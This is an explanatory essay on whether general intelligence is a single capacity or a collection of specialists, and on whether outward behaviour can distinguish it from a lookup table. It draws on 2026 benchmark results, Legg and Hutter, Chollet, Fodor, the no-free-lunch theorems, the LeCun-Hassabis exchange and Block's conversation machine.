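# Is general intelligence one capacity or many, and could one tell it from a lookup table?

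## Two questions about a system that seems able to do anything

General intelligence is the ability to solve, or learn to solve, problems across a very wide range of subjects, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have one such capacity or many separate ones. Now that computer programs answer questions in almost every field, the same argument has started about machines. There is also a doubt about machines that hardly arises for people, which is whether they work out their answers or only look them up in a very large store.

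Most of these programs are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units whose connections change during training. It first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in early 2026, is a convenient example because several groups have tested it in largely unrelated fields, though stronger models have appeared since.

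In law, Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a league table of models on legal reasoning tasks, had it at 87.40% in October 2026, about one point behind the leader. It also wrote essays for the Thai bar exam. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) puts its mark at 20 out of 30, where 15 is a pass and only 15 of the 42 students in the comparison got that far. On the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad it earned 48.95 points out of 60 in *ScienceArena* (2026), well above the threshold for a gold medal, though the human winner had 57.1. And it plays chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had it play 32 games against chess programs of varying strength and estimated its rating at 2201 on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. That is the level of a good amateur. (Chess ratings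 for language models depend a great deal on the set-up, and other tests have put this one far lower.)

A system is a black box to anyone who can see its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Its behaviour is what it would output for each possible input, including those nobody ever gives it, so even a very long exam only samples its behaviour. Its mechanism is the internal process that turns inputs into outputs. Two systems can agree on every question in an exam and have quite different mechanisms, so the marks above are weaker evidence about the mechanism than they seem.

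### Computed or retrieved, one or many

A child asked for seven times eight may remember 56 from the multiplication table or add up seven eights. A lookup table works only in the first way. It pairs each possible input with a stored answer, and the only computation is finding the entry. The school table up to twelve times twelve has 144 entries and no answer for 13 times 14, whereas the procedure for long multiplication fits on a page and works for any two whole numbers. Programmers have also built lookup tables for chess endings, which store the outcome of essentially every position with seven pieces or fewer. A program with access to these tables can play such endings perfectly without analysing them.

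Most exams mix the two kinds of demand. LegalBench separates tasks in which a model must recall a rule from tasks in which it must predict a legal outcome. A store of statutes would be enough for the recall tasks, but predicting an outcome seems to require more, unless the store already contains the outcome for those exact facts.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a language model answered every question correctly on an officially disclosed LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Because the test was public, the model might have seen the answers in training. Ku shuffled the answer choices, which would have lowered the score of a model that had memorized only the letter of each right answer, and found no meaningful effect across eight models. However, shuffling would not affect a model that had memorized the wording of the right answers. Removing the thinking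 phase, the working that these models write out before they answer, lowered the best models' accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly in logical reasoning, so the written working evidently contributes to the answer on some questions. Most of the accuracy remained without it, though, and either memory or unwritten computation inside the network could account for that.

Whether a system uses one mechanism or several is a separate question from whether it computes or retrieves its answers. A domain is a class of problems, such as chess or grammar, that one mechanism could in principle handle alone, and a specialist is a mechanism that works in only one domain. A system made of specialists also needs a router to decide which specialist handles each input. Combining the two questions gives four pure cases.

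| | One mechanism | Many mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers computed** | A theorem prover that takes the rules of chess, a statute or the laws of chemistry as premises and derives every answer by the same rules of inference | A chess engine, a program for chemical structures and a program for contracts, with a router in front |
| **Answers retrieved** | One table for all subjects, such as an imagined store with a sensible reply for every possible hour-long conversation | A store of chess endings, a table of boiling points and an index of court rulings, with a router in front |

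The imagined store is the philosopher Ned Block's conversation machine, which no one could build but which has had a long career in argument.

A system made of specialists (the right-hand column) has not necessarily memorised its answers (the bottom row). Bhaskar and colleagues' chess system, QUEEN, shows this. It joins two networks that were trained separately. One, Leela, only evaluates chess positions. The other is a small general-purpose language model with little or no chess in its training, and new connections let it draw on Leela's internal states while it writes. After seven rounds of further training, QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, nearly 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers removed Leela from an early version and instead gave the language model a written list of the pieces and their squares, the rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same rating as a rival model that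 lost all 32 of its games. At that stage, then, the chess skill depended on Leela, which has no use in law or chemistry.

Yet Leela computes its answers, by any ordinary standard, rather than looking them up in a table of positions. It takes in the 64 squares of a board that may never have occurred before and passes them through fifteen layers of arithmetic to produce probabilities for each legal move and for a win, draw or loss. It does this in only one domain. QUEEN also covers a single subject, but Bhaskar and colleagues propose the same recipe for robotics and computer use, and an engineer could put several such systems behind a router to make a collection of specialists that contains no lookup table.

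A system must also be able to use a specialist's output to benefit from it. When the researchers kept Leela but skipped the lessons in which the language model learned to interpret it, the rating was again 514.

The difference between one capacity and many almost disappears in the bottom row. Joining a chess table and a law table produces one bigger table with the same entries, which gives the same answers by the same kind of search. A chess engine and a contract program do not merge this way, because each consists of steps that make no sense on the other's problems. The question of one or many therefore matters mostly for systems that compute.

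Real systems need not fit neatly into one cell. A chess program can take its opening moves from a store and calculate the rest. The essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* sketches an "ensemble" general intelligence, which meets each class of problems with a narrow optimiser, a procedure suited to that class. According to the essay, the agent would in practice generate each optimiser when it was needed, and need not store all possible optimisers or implement anything like a lookup table. Such an agent would have one mechanism for making optimisers and many for solving problems, so whether it is "one or many" depends on what is being counted.

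### Three things "single" can mean

People who call intelligence a single thing may mean a single score that ranks systems, a single learning procedure through which a system acquires every skill, or a single process at work whenever the system solves a problem.

The score is the easiest to obtain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one statistical factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the results of 156 language models on ten standard tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists summarise in a factor called g. Such a score is useful for ranking models, but it can hide differences in what they do well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into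 one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering Fable led by 167 to 164, so someone choosing a model for programming by the overall index would have picked the weaker one.

The claim that a system has a single learning procedure is stronger, since it concerns how the system acquired its skills. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned both chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself under one training procedure. However, that procedure produced a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play shogi.

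The strongest claim is that a single process is at work, meaning that some of the steps that actually solve the problem, such as comparing alternatives or drawing out consequences, are the same in chess as in law. Running the chess engine and the contract program on the same processor is not enough, because that would make the claim trivially true of any computer.

In people, these three do not always occur together. Two people may get the same total on an intelligence test although one has a large vocabulary and is slow at puzzles and the other is the reverse, so they evidently reached that score in different ways. A student may learn chess openings and the names of organic compounds by the same routine of reading, practice and correction, yet end up with separate skills, since knowing openings does not help her name a compound. Conversely, she learned the grammar of her first language as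 a small child without lessons, and long division at school with many, but both a long sentence and a long division require her to hold something in mind for a few seconds while she deals with the rest. If she uses the same short-term memory for both, two skills that she acquired quite differently share a process.

Macmillan's *What Is Intelligence?*, a textbook chapter, asks whether human intelligence is a single trait, a few abilities or many processes, and answers "All of the above". It relies on the psychologist John Carroll's survey of the research, in which each finer level of description helps predict a particular performance more accurately, such as how long a list of words or numbers a person can repeat. This is a reasonable way to describe test results, but it doesn't establish whether any common process lies behind the general level.

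*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings. It takes the stronger position that this ability is not a unified capacity and that any reduction of it to a single quantity is arbitrary. Under this definition, a large enough collection of specialists could qualify. This report's definition also leaves the mechanism open, but it requires the ability to learn in unfamiliar subjects, which a fixed collection may lack.

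### What one should expect on untried problems

A system's mechanism matters in practice because it changes what one should expect on problems that nobody has tried. A lookup table with no entry for a problem cannot answer it, even if the table covers a very similar one. A collection of specialists should do well on new problems inside its domains. Unless its parts can share partial results, it may do badly on a problem that falls between those domains, such as a patent dispute that depends on whether two compounds are the same. A general process should make some progress even in a field that is new to it.

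These expectations can be tested, though a test may bear on only one of the two questions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 program-generated positions that appear in no other source, so no model can have stored a published solution. When the test came out in December 2025, the best language models solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five experienced human players each tried a sample of 20, and the top two got 75%. A model that does well on these puzzles has not simply copied an answer from its training text. But Stockfish, the chess engine that supplied the answer key, also finds the right moves, and it can only play chess. Success on the puzzles is therefore hardly any evidence about whether the solver has one capacity or many.

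Newer models can do much more than solve puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The model could not have found that proof in any published text. The announcement also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a player must learn to handle unfamiliar environments.

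Even so, success on hard problems does not reliably predict success on easier ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across four closely related prompts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that such lapses do not on their own show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. The distribution of the errors is more suggestive. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. A collection of specialists with a weak one for vision would produce that pattern, but so would a single general reasoner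 working from a poor picture.

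## What one general ability would be, and what a collection would be

A general reasoner with poor vision and a collection of specialists that includes a weak one for vision can get the same test scores. Telling them apart requires describing each as something an engineer could try to build, including what its parts are and what they do when a new problem arises. The best-known mathematical account of general intelligence is a natural place to start, although it doesn't describe any parts.

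### A score that ignores the mechanism

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards from it in return. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice after some rounds and change its guess.

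To turn the idea into a number, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The agent, π, is formally a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. Each μ is an environment, and E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

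The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The weights cannot all be equal, because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because it favours agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58 next.

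IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. It would get a great deal of reward in chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that records which rewards followed which actions and, nine times out of ten, repeats whatever has worked best so far. This learner would be hopeless at chess but would still score higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

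Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the "reference machine" that runs the programs, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can be enough to change which of two agents ranks higher. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

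In Legg and Hutter's formula, π is only a rule from histories to actions, and no term represents how the agent arrives at an action. They defend this omission. In reply to the objection from Block's conversation machine, they write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers, so long as it succeeds. Their measure therefore gives "general" a precise meaning, but it would give identical scores to a single process, a collection of specialists and a lookup table that behaved identically.

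### Efficiency at acquiring skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system's makers built in, how much practice it had, and how far the test departs from that practice. If two people start with the same knowledge and take the same chess lessons, the one who ends up playing better has shown more intelligence. Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence, because developers can produce any amount of it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

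Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. In a game-playing project, the intelligent system is the training procedure, and the finished network that plays the game is only a skill program. He also gives a formula for how hard it is to generalise from practice to test:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and S is the shortest one that reaches the required skill in the test. H is length in bits (the quantity Legg and Hutter write as K), and H(S | T) is the number of bits needed to produce S given T. GD runs from 0 to 1. Suppose training consists of two products, 3 × 4 and 5 × 6. The shortest program that gets these right just stores 12 and 30, which is almost no help in writing a program that multiplies any two numbers, so GD is close to 1. After ten thousand products, storing the answers takes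 more bits than storing the method of multiplication. The shortest training program is then the method itself, and GD falls to about 0.

A lookup table whose makers entered every answer would not count as intelligent under this definition, since all its skill was built in. But applying the definition requires knowing what went into the system, which a black box's outputs do not reveal. The definition also does not settle whether there is one mechanism or many. In Chollet's simplified version, the system starts afresh on each task and writes a separate skill program for it, much as AlphaZero's training procedure produced one network for chess and another for shogi. A system could therefore be very intelligent in his sense and still perform every task with a specialized program.

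### A single process that writes its own heuristics

Thane Ruthenis goes further and tries to say what the single process would do. His essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He uses two analogies to make this seem less strange. A computing system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can, and a system that falls just short is much more limited. In probability theory, a few modest requirements on consistent reasoning determine the rules that any correct reasoner must follow.

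Ruthenis argues that people can learn to think about anything that mathematics can describe. They cope with complexity by replacing many parts with one idea, so that a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. Each new idea follows its own rules, which nobody could have listed beforehand, so an agent in a large world needs some way to handle objects of any kind. He describes this component as a "heuristics generator" that soon works out some guidelines for doing well in an unfamiliar environment. The agent may still use old shortcuts, but only after using the general process to judge that a shortcut suits the case.

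Ruthenis contrasts this with language models, which he pictures as trees of modules. If a user sets the made-up word "vulpnftj" equal to −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, a model answers 2. On his account, the model already has a module with blanks for a variable's name and value, and the prompt only fills them in. That module sits beneath more abstract ones for equations and for mathematics in general. The modules can be combined in an enormous number of ways, but they were all produced in training, and the model cannot make a new one while it is in use.

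The analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't give his argument enough support. An ordinary laptop is Turing-complete apart from its finite memory, and it can run a collection of specialists as well as a single reasoner, so a threshold in what a system can compute does not imply that one process does the computing. His picture of language models is weak for a different reason: it can accommodate almost any result. If a model helps to prove a new theorem about prime numbers, one can always suppose that the tree was a little deeper than it seemed.

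### Minds made of specialists

The rival design, a collection of specialized abilities, comes mostly from psychology. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on fast, automatic modules that each deal with one kind of input. For Fodor, their most important property is that they cannot draw on the rest of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor did not think the whole mind works this way. When people decide what to believe, any fact may bear on any other (botany might bear on astronomy, if someone saw the connection), so a module cut off from other knowledge could not make that decision. His account therefore combines specialized modules for perception and language with a more general system for forming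 beliefs, and he was pessimistic that anyone could explain the general system.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extended modules to reasoning too, a view known as massive modularity. They compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. They argued that natural selection rewards success at particular problems, such as choosing food, choosing a mate or avoiding cheats, and that what counts as success differs from one problem to the next. A learner with no built-in assumptions would also face too many possibilities to sort through in a lifetime.

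Their best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle. People must decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and most choose wrongly. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the minor, although the logic is the same. Cosmides attributed the difference to a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Critics answered that the drinking rule makes it obvious which cases matter, which would also help a general reasoner, so the puzzle doesn't settle the question.

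Chollet objects that the purely modular view leaves out how far people go beyond the problems their ancestors faced, as when they play the piano or solve problems in linear algebra. He also rejects the opposite view, that the mind is a blank slate that can learn anything from experience, because people are born with assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space. He thinks these assumptions make fast learning possible.

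*The Society of Mind* (1986), by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, describes a child's mind as a crowd of simple "agents", none of which is intelligent alone. An agent called Builder makes towers of blocks by calling on Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put. These agents divide the work by step, not by subject, so Find could also help with shoes or a lost book. A mind could therefore have thousands of parts and still use the same process in chess and in law, as long as both subjects called on the same parts. Whether intelligence is one capacity or many depends on whether different domains share parts, not on how many parts there are.

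In engineering, the simplest collection is a set of domain specialists joined by a router. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that some current models already send each query to a subset of their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and they take this as an admission that uniform processing has limits. That is a lot to infer from the design, since the router in such a model usually chooses again for every word or fragment of a word, and nothing ties a given subset to a domain such as chemistry or law.

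Routing a problem to the right specialist also takes ability. Fodor used this point to argue against massive modularity in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Before a cheat detector can work on a situation, some other part of the mind must recognise that the situation involves an exchange, and to do so it must examine situations of every kind. That part is either more general than the specialists it serves or needs a router of its own.

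Combining the results is a further difficulty. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with imaginary minds that score from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability. A mind's power is the product of its three scores, so one with 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. Suppose it joins a mind with 5, 100 and 5, but they work together so badly that the pair scores only 21, 21 and 5. The pair's power is then 2,205, less than either mind had alone. A commenter on the essay gives the example of planning a voyage like Columbus's. One specialist might predict how to win over a royal patron and another the state of the ships, but something must still decide how much time to spend on each problem.

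### Specialists made to order

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts an ensemble that selects or generates narrow optimisers as problems require with a "compact" general intelligence. A compact intelligence would be a single procedure that works efficiently across real-world problems and is not built from narrower procedures.

A commenter replied that the ensemble combines two different things, and proposed three classes. A "simple" intelligence applies one process to everything. An "ensemble specialized" intelligence has a fixed set of specialists and can do little outside their specialties. A "universally adaptable" intelligence falls between the two, because it needs a special process for each class of task but can make new ones as required. The essay's author agreed that he had mostly meant the in-between class. The commenter thought people had something of both the adaptable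 and the fixed kind.

These designs should improve in different ways. In a simple intelligence, a better process helps in every domain. In a fixed collection, a better chess specialist helps only with chess. In an adaptable system, a better specialist also helps only in its own domain, but a better maker of specialists should speed up learning in every new domain without raising performance in the old ones. The commenter sensibly added that even a simple intelligence that gets better at chess will partly be learning particular arrangements of pieces, which won't help it play Go.

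This intermediate design, in which one system makes many finished skills, deserves more attention than it usually gets because it satisfies much of what each side wants. Ruthenis's heuristics generator and Chollet's system that writes skill programs are both close to it.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

People who think general intelligence is a collection of abilities often appeal to a mathematical result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it for a finite set of options, a finite set of values, and every possible function that assigns a value to each option. Each function is one conceivable problem. A search algorithm tries an option, sees its value, and chooses the next based on everything seen so far, never trying the same one twice. For any number of tries and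 any way of scoring the sequence of values seen, any two such algorithms get each possible score on exactly the same number of functions.

An example with four doors shows why. Each door may or may not have a prize behind it, which makes 16 possible arrangements. Ann opens door 1 and then door 2. Ben opens door 4, then opens door 3 if he found a prize and door 1 if he didn't. Each of them finds no prize in 4 of the 16 arrangements, one prize in 8 and two prizes in 4. Ben gains nothing by basing his second choice on his first result because, whatever he found, any unopened door has a prize behind it in exactly half of the arrangements still possible.

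The same thing happens over some smaller sets of problems. Suppose there are exactly two prizes. The table shows how many doors each searcher must open to find the first one.

| Prizes behind doors | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 2, 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

If prizes always lie behind neighbouring doors, however, only the top three rows can occur. The first order then takes 6 openings in all and the second only 4. The second order takes more openings than the first across the bottom three rows, but this makes no difference here because those rows never occur.

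A later version of the theorem shows that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, every algorithm does equally well if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the values among the options always gives another function in the set. The set of all six pairs of doors meets this condition, but the set of three neighbouring pairs does not, because swapping doors 2 and 4 turns the pair 1 and 2 into the pair 1 and 4, which are not neighbours.

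Closed sets are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula for counting them, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of four-door problems are closed, and the share shrinks quickly as problems grow. Igel and Toussaint recognise that rarity alone proves little, because the rare sets might be the ones that occur in practice. They therefore add that a set cannot be closed if neighbouring options never differ by as much as the best and worst options do. For example, one more gram of salt does not turn the best possible soup into the worst. When some problems are likelier than others, the tie requires every rearrangement of the same values to be equally likely, so a year of daily temperatures would have to be as likely in shuffled order as in calendar order.

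A matching result holds for learning from examples when errors are counted only on cases outside the training data. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this restriction to the ban on trying an option twice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the result gives little reason to expect a separate learner for each domain. Almost all conceivable datasets are patternless, but real ones are disproportionately simple, and neural networks seem to be biased toward simplicity too. Network designs meant for vision could even compress data from apparently unrelated domains, which requires finding regularities in that data.

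No method beats blind search across all conceivable worlds, but the theorem leaves broad competence in the actual world possible. It also does not establish that a single compact method exists. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* suggests that this is a matter of degree, and that a general method should help more in a world with more structure. The same commenter doubted this, with good reason. A flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes has plenty of structure, but exploiting it means learning where each spike is and dealing with it separately, so an orderly world can still reward specialists.

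### LeCun, Hassabis and two meanings of "specialised"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general from the inside. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot remember and search enough of the possible moves. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him making much the same point in Paris in February 2025.

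Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess.

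Neither thinks a finite mind can succeed in every conceivable world. The example of the doors shows why Hassabis's distinction is a good one. The searcher who starts in the middle is "specialised" in neighbouring prizes, but this is no handicap if all prizes are neighbours. A mind suited to the regularities of the actual world could be specialised in the same harmless way.

His appeal to what brains could learn in principle is much weaker, because with unlimited time, memory and data, one could also fill a lookup table for any finite set of problems. Goldfeder and colleagues, a group that includes LeCun, make a related reply. They argue that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Chollet gives an example of such a blind spot. People are nearly optimal at finding a short route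 through a small number of points on a page, apparently because they can see it, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. Human ability does seem to depend on how well the problem fits the equipment people were born with.

Still, people can be bad at finding long routes, or worse than a machine at chess, and be able to learn law, carpentry and chemistry. General intelligence requires that kind of breadth, and people have it. Goldfeder and colleagues would call this a misuse of "general", but that is a disagreement about what the word means.

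Goldfeder and colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on the word. A system that spreads finite energy over endlessly many tasks has almost none for each, so they conclude that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs. This would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but arithmetic learned once serves both the chemist and the accountant, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. How much they share depends on the world and the learner, and cannot be derived from the theorem.

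LeCun uses "specialised" to describe how many of the conceivable problems a mind can handle, not how many mechanisms it contains. A single process tuned to this world would be specialised by his standard, and a large enough collection of specialised mechanisms, with a part that could make new ones, might be general by Hassabis's.

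## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the mechanism

Suppose an examiner can ask a system any questions she likes but cannot look inside it. The system does well in every field, and she wants to know whether its answers come from one general process, a collection of specialised ones, or a lookup table. She cannot find out by asking questions, however difficult, because for any system one can describe another that works differently and gives exactly the same answers.

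### How to build a twin

Multiplying two digits from 1 to 9 is a small example, with 81 possible questions. One system might answer all of them by repeated addition. Another might have nine specialists and a router that picks one by the first digit. The specialist for nines writes one less than the second digit and then ten minus the second digit, so 9 × 7 gives a 6 followed by a 3. The specialist for fives halves the second digit and multiplies by ten. Neither method works for sevens. A third system could store the 81 products. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which of the three systems produced them.

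Conversation is harder to handle, because a sensible reply depends on what came before. For example, "How old is she?" has no fixed answer. The argument therefore deals with input histories, meaning everything the system has received so far, in order.

1. Take any generally intelligent system, G. For each possible input history h, write G(h) for what G outputs next.
2. Divide the possible histories into classes, C₁ to Cₙ, so that every history falls into exactly one class. One class might contain the histories that end in a question about chess, and another those that end in a question about contracts.
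3. Give each class a specialist, Sᵢ, that reproduces G's outputs there, so that Sᵢ(h) = G(h) for every h in Cᵢ. What Sᵢ would do with other histories does not matter, since it never receives them.
4. Add a router that works out which class a history belongs to and passes it to the right specialist.
5. Every history now reaches a specialist that gives G's output for it. The collection and G therefore match on every possible history.
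6. A test of outputs consists of supplying inputs and recording what comes back. It must give the same result for both systems, even if the examiner chooses each question in the light of earlier answers.
7. Now shrink the classes until each contains a single history. Each specialist has only one thing to output, and the router only has to find it. The collection has become a lookup table, and it still matches G.

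This version assumes that G always gives the same output after the same history. If G's outputs were partly random, the twin would have to store probabilities and record its own earlier outputs, but the argument would otherwise be the same.

Step 3 alone does not rule out general ability inside the twin. An engineer could satisfy it by installing a complete copy of G for every class, so that each "specialist" was a general system that received only one kind of question. The router could also have general ability. Step 7 shows that neither is necessary. If the alphabet is finite and conversations have a maximum length, there are finitely many histories, so each specialist could be a table for its own class. A twin with no general ability anywhere inside it is therefore always possible. The argument does not guarantee a twin whose specialists are more than tables, such as a real chess engine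 and a real contract program that reproduce G's answers by their own methods.

General intelligence includes the ability to learn, but teaching the system something would not expose the table. Suppose the examiner explains an invented card game on Monday and asks on Tuesday which card to lead. Monday's lesson is part of Tuesday's input history, so the table has one entry for the question after the lesson and another for the question without it. After the lesson, it gives the answer G would have given, so it appears to the examiner to have learned the game.

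### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block worked out the lookup-table case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence consists in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) traces the idea to a passing remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956.

The best-known version of that view came out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block first revised the test so that he would be attacking the best definition his opponents could have. One problem was that human judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical, and very simple programs could fool them. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key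 words. A remark about one's father might produce "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Block therefore dropped the judge and granted that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without already relying on the idea of intelligence. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, because a paralysed person may be unable to reply, and a prisoner may have good reason to act stupid, but both can still be intelligent. His "neo-Turing Test conception" defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, in words, to any sequence of verbal inputs. This includes everything the questioner might have said as well as what she did say.

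This definition is harder to refute than similar definitions of other mental states. Philosophers can object to the idea that pain is a tendency to wince and groan by pointing to an actor who feigns pain perfectly. It is much less clear how anything unintelligent could perfectly feign intelligence, which is what Block designed his machine to do.

Block starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. This set is finite because English has finitely many words. A large, well-funded team picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and records them on tape for a machine to search. When the questioner types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The questioner then types C, and the machine finds the strings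 that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

A second version searches a tree. The programmers choose just one reply to each thing the questioner can say, then one reply to each thing she can say after that, and so on. With ten possible remarks at each turn, five sensible replies to each and three exchanges, the string-searcher needs 125,000 strings and the tree-searcher only 1,110 replies. For real conversation, either version would be far too large to build. McDermott points out that the table must also store the timing of each reply. Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both at the same speed would reveal that the replies came from a machine.

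According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. The capacity to reply still belongs to the machine, because the programmers never hear the questions. A two-way radio is different, since it gives sensible replies only when an intelligent person at the other end hears the questions. Block concludes that the machine's capacity to reply is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

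Block's verdict applies to the lookup table in step 7 and does not automatically extend to the collections in steps 3 to 6, because a specialist that analyses chess positions does much more than find an entry. Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is. He also suspects that some machines that compute their answers would fail to think, such as one that worked out what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. But he concedes that he has not properly argued for this. His example therefore bears mainly on whether a system computes or retrieves its answers. One needs the specialists and the router to show that behaviour also leaves open whether there is one mechanism or many.

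### Martians, a chess trick and very long tests

Block argues that we can judge a mind by its inner workings without being prejudiced against minds unlike our own. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones, as though two teams of engineers had made different design choices. One design might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate each sentence into a logical notation, which takes extra work but makes the inferences simpler. Block agrees that it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because of such a difference. His view, psychologism, rules out at least one kind of processing as unintelligent, but many other kinds may still count as intelligent.

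Block can therefore accept part of what the philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in 1976. Dummett held that if a Martian or a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a human language, we would be as justified in crediting it with implicit knowledge of how the language works as we are in crediting a person, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. As Block reads him, Dummett thinks internal processing matters only in so far as it affects actual or potential behaviour. They agree about the Martian but disagree about the lookup table, which on Dummett's view would apparently know English.

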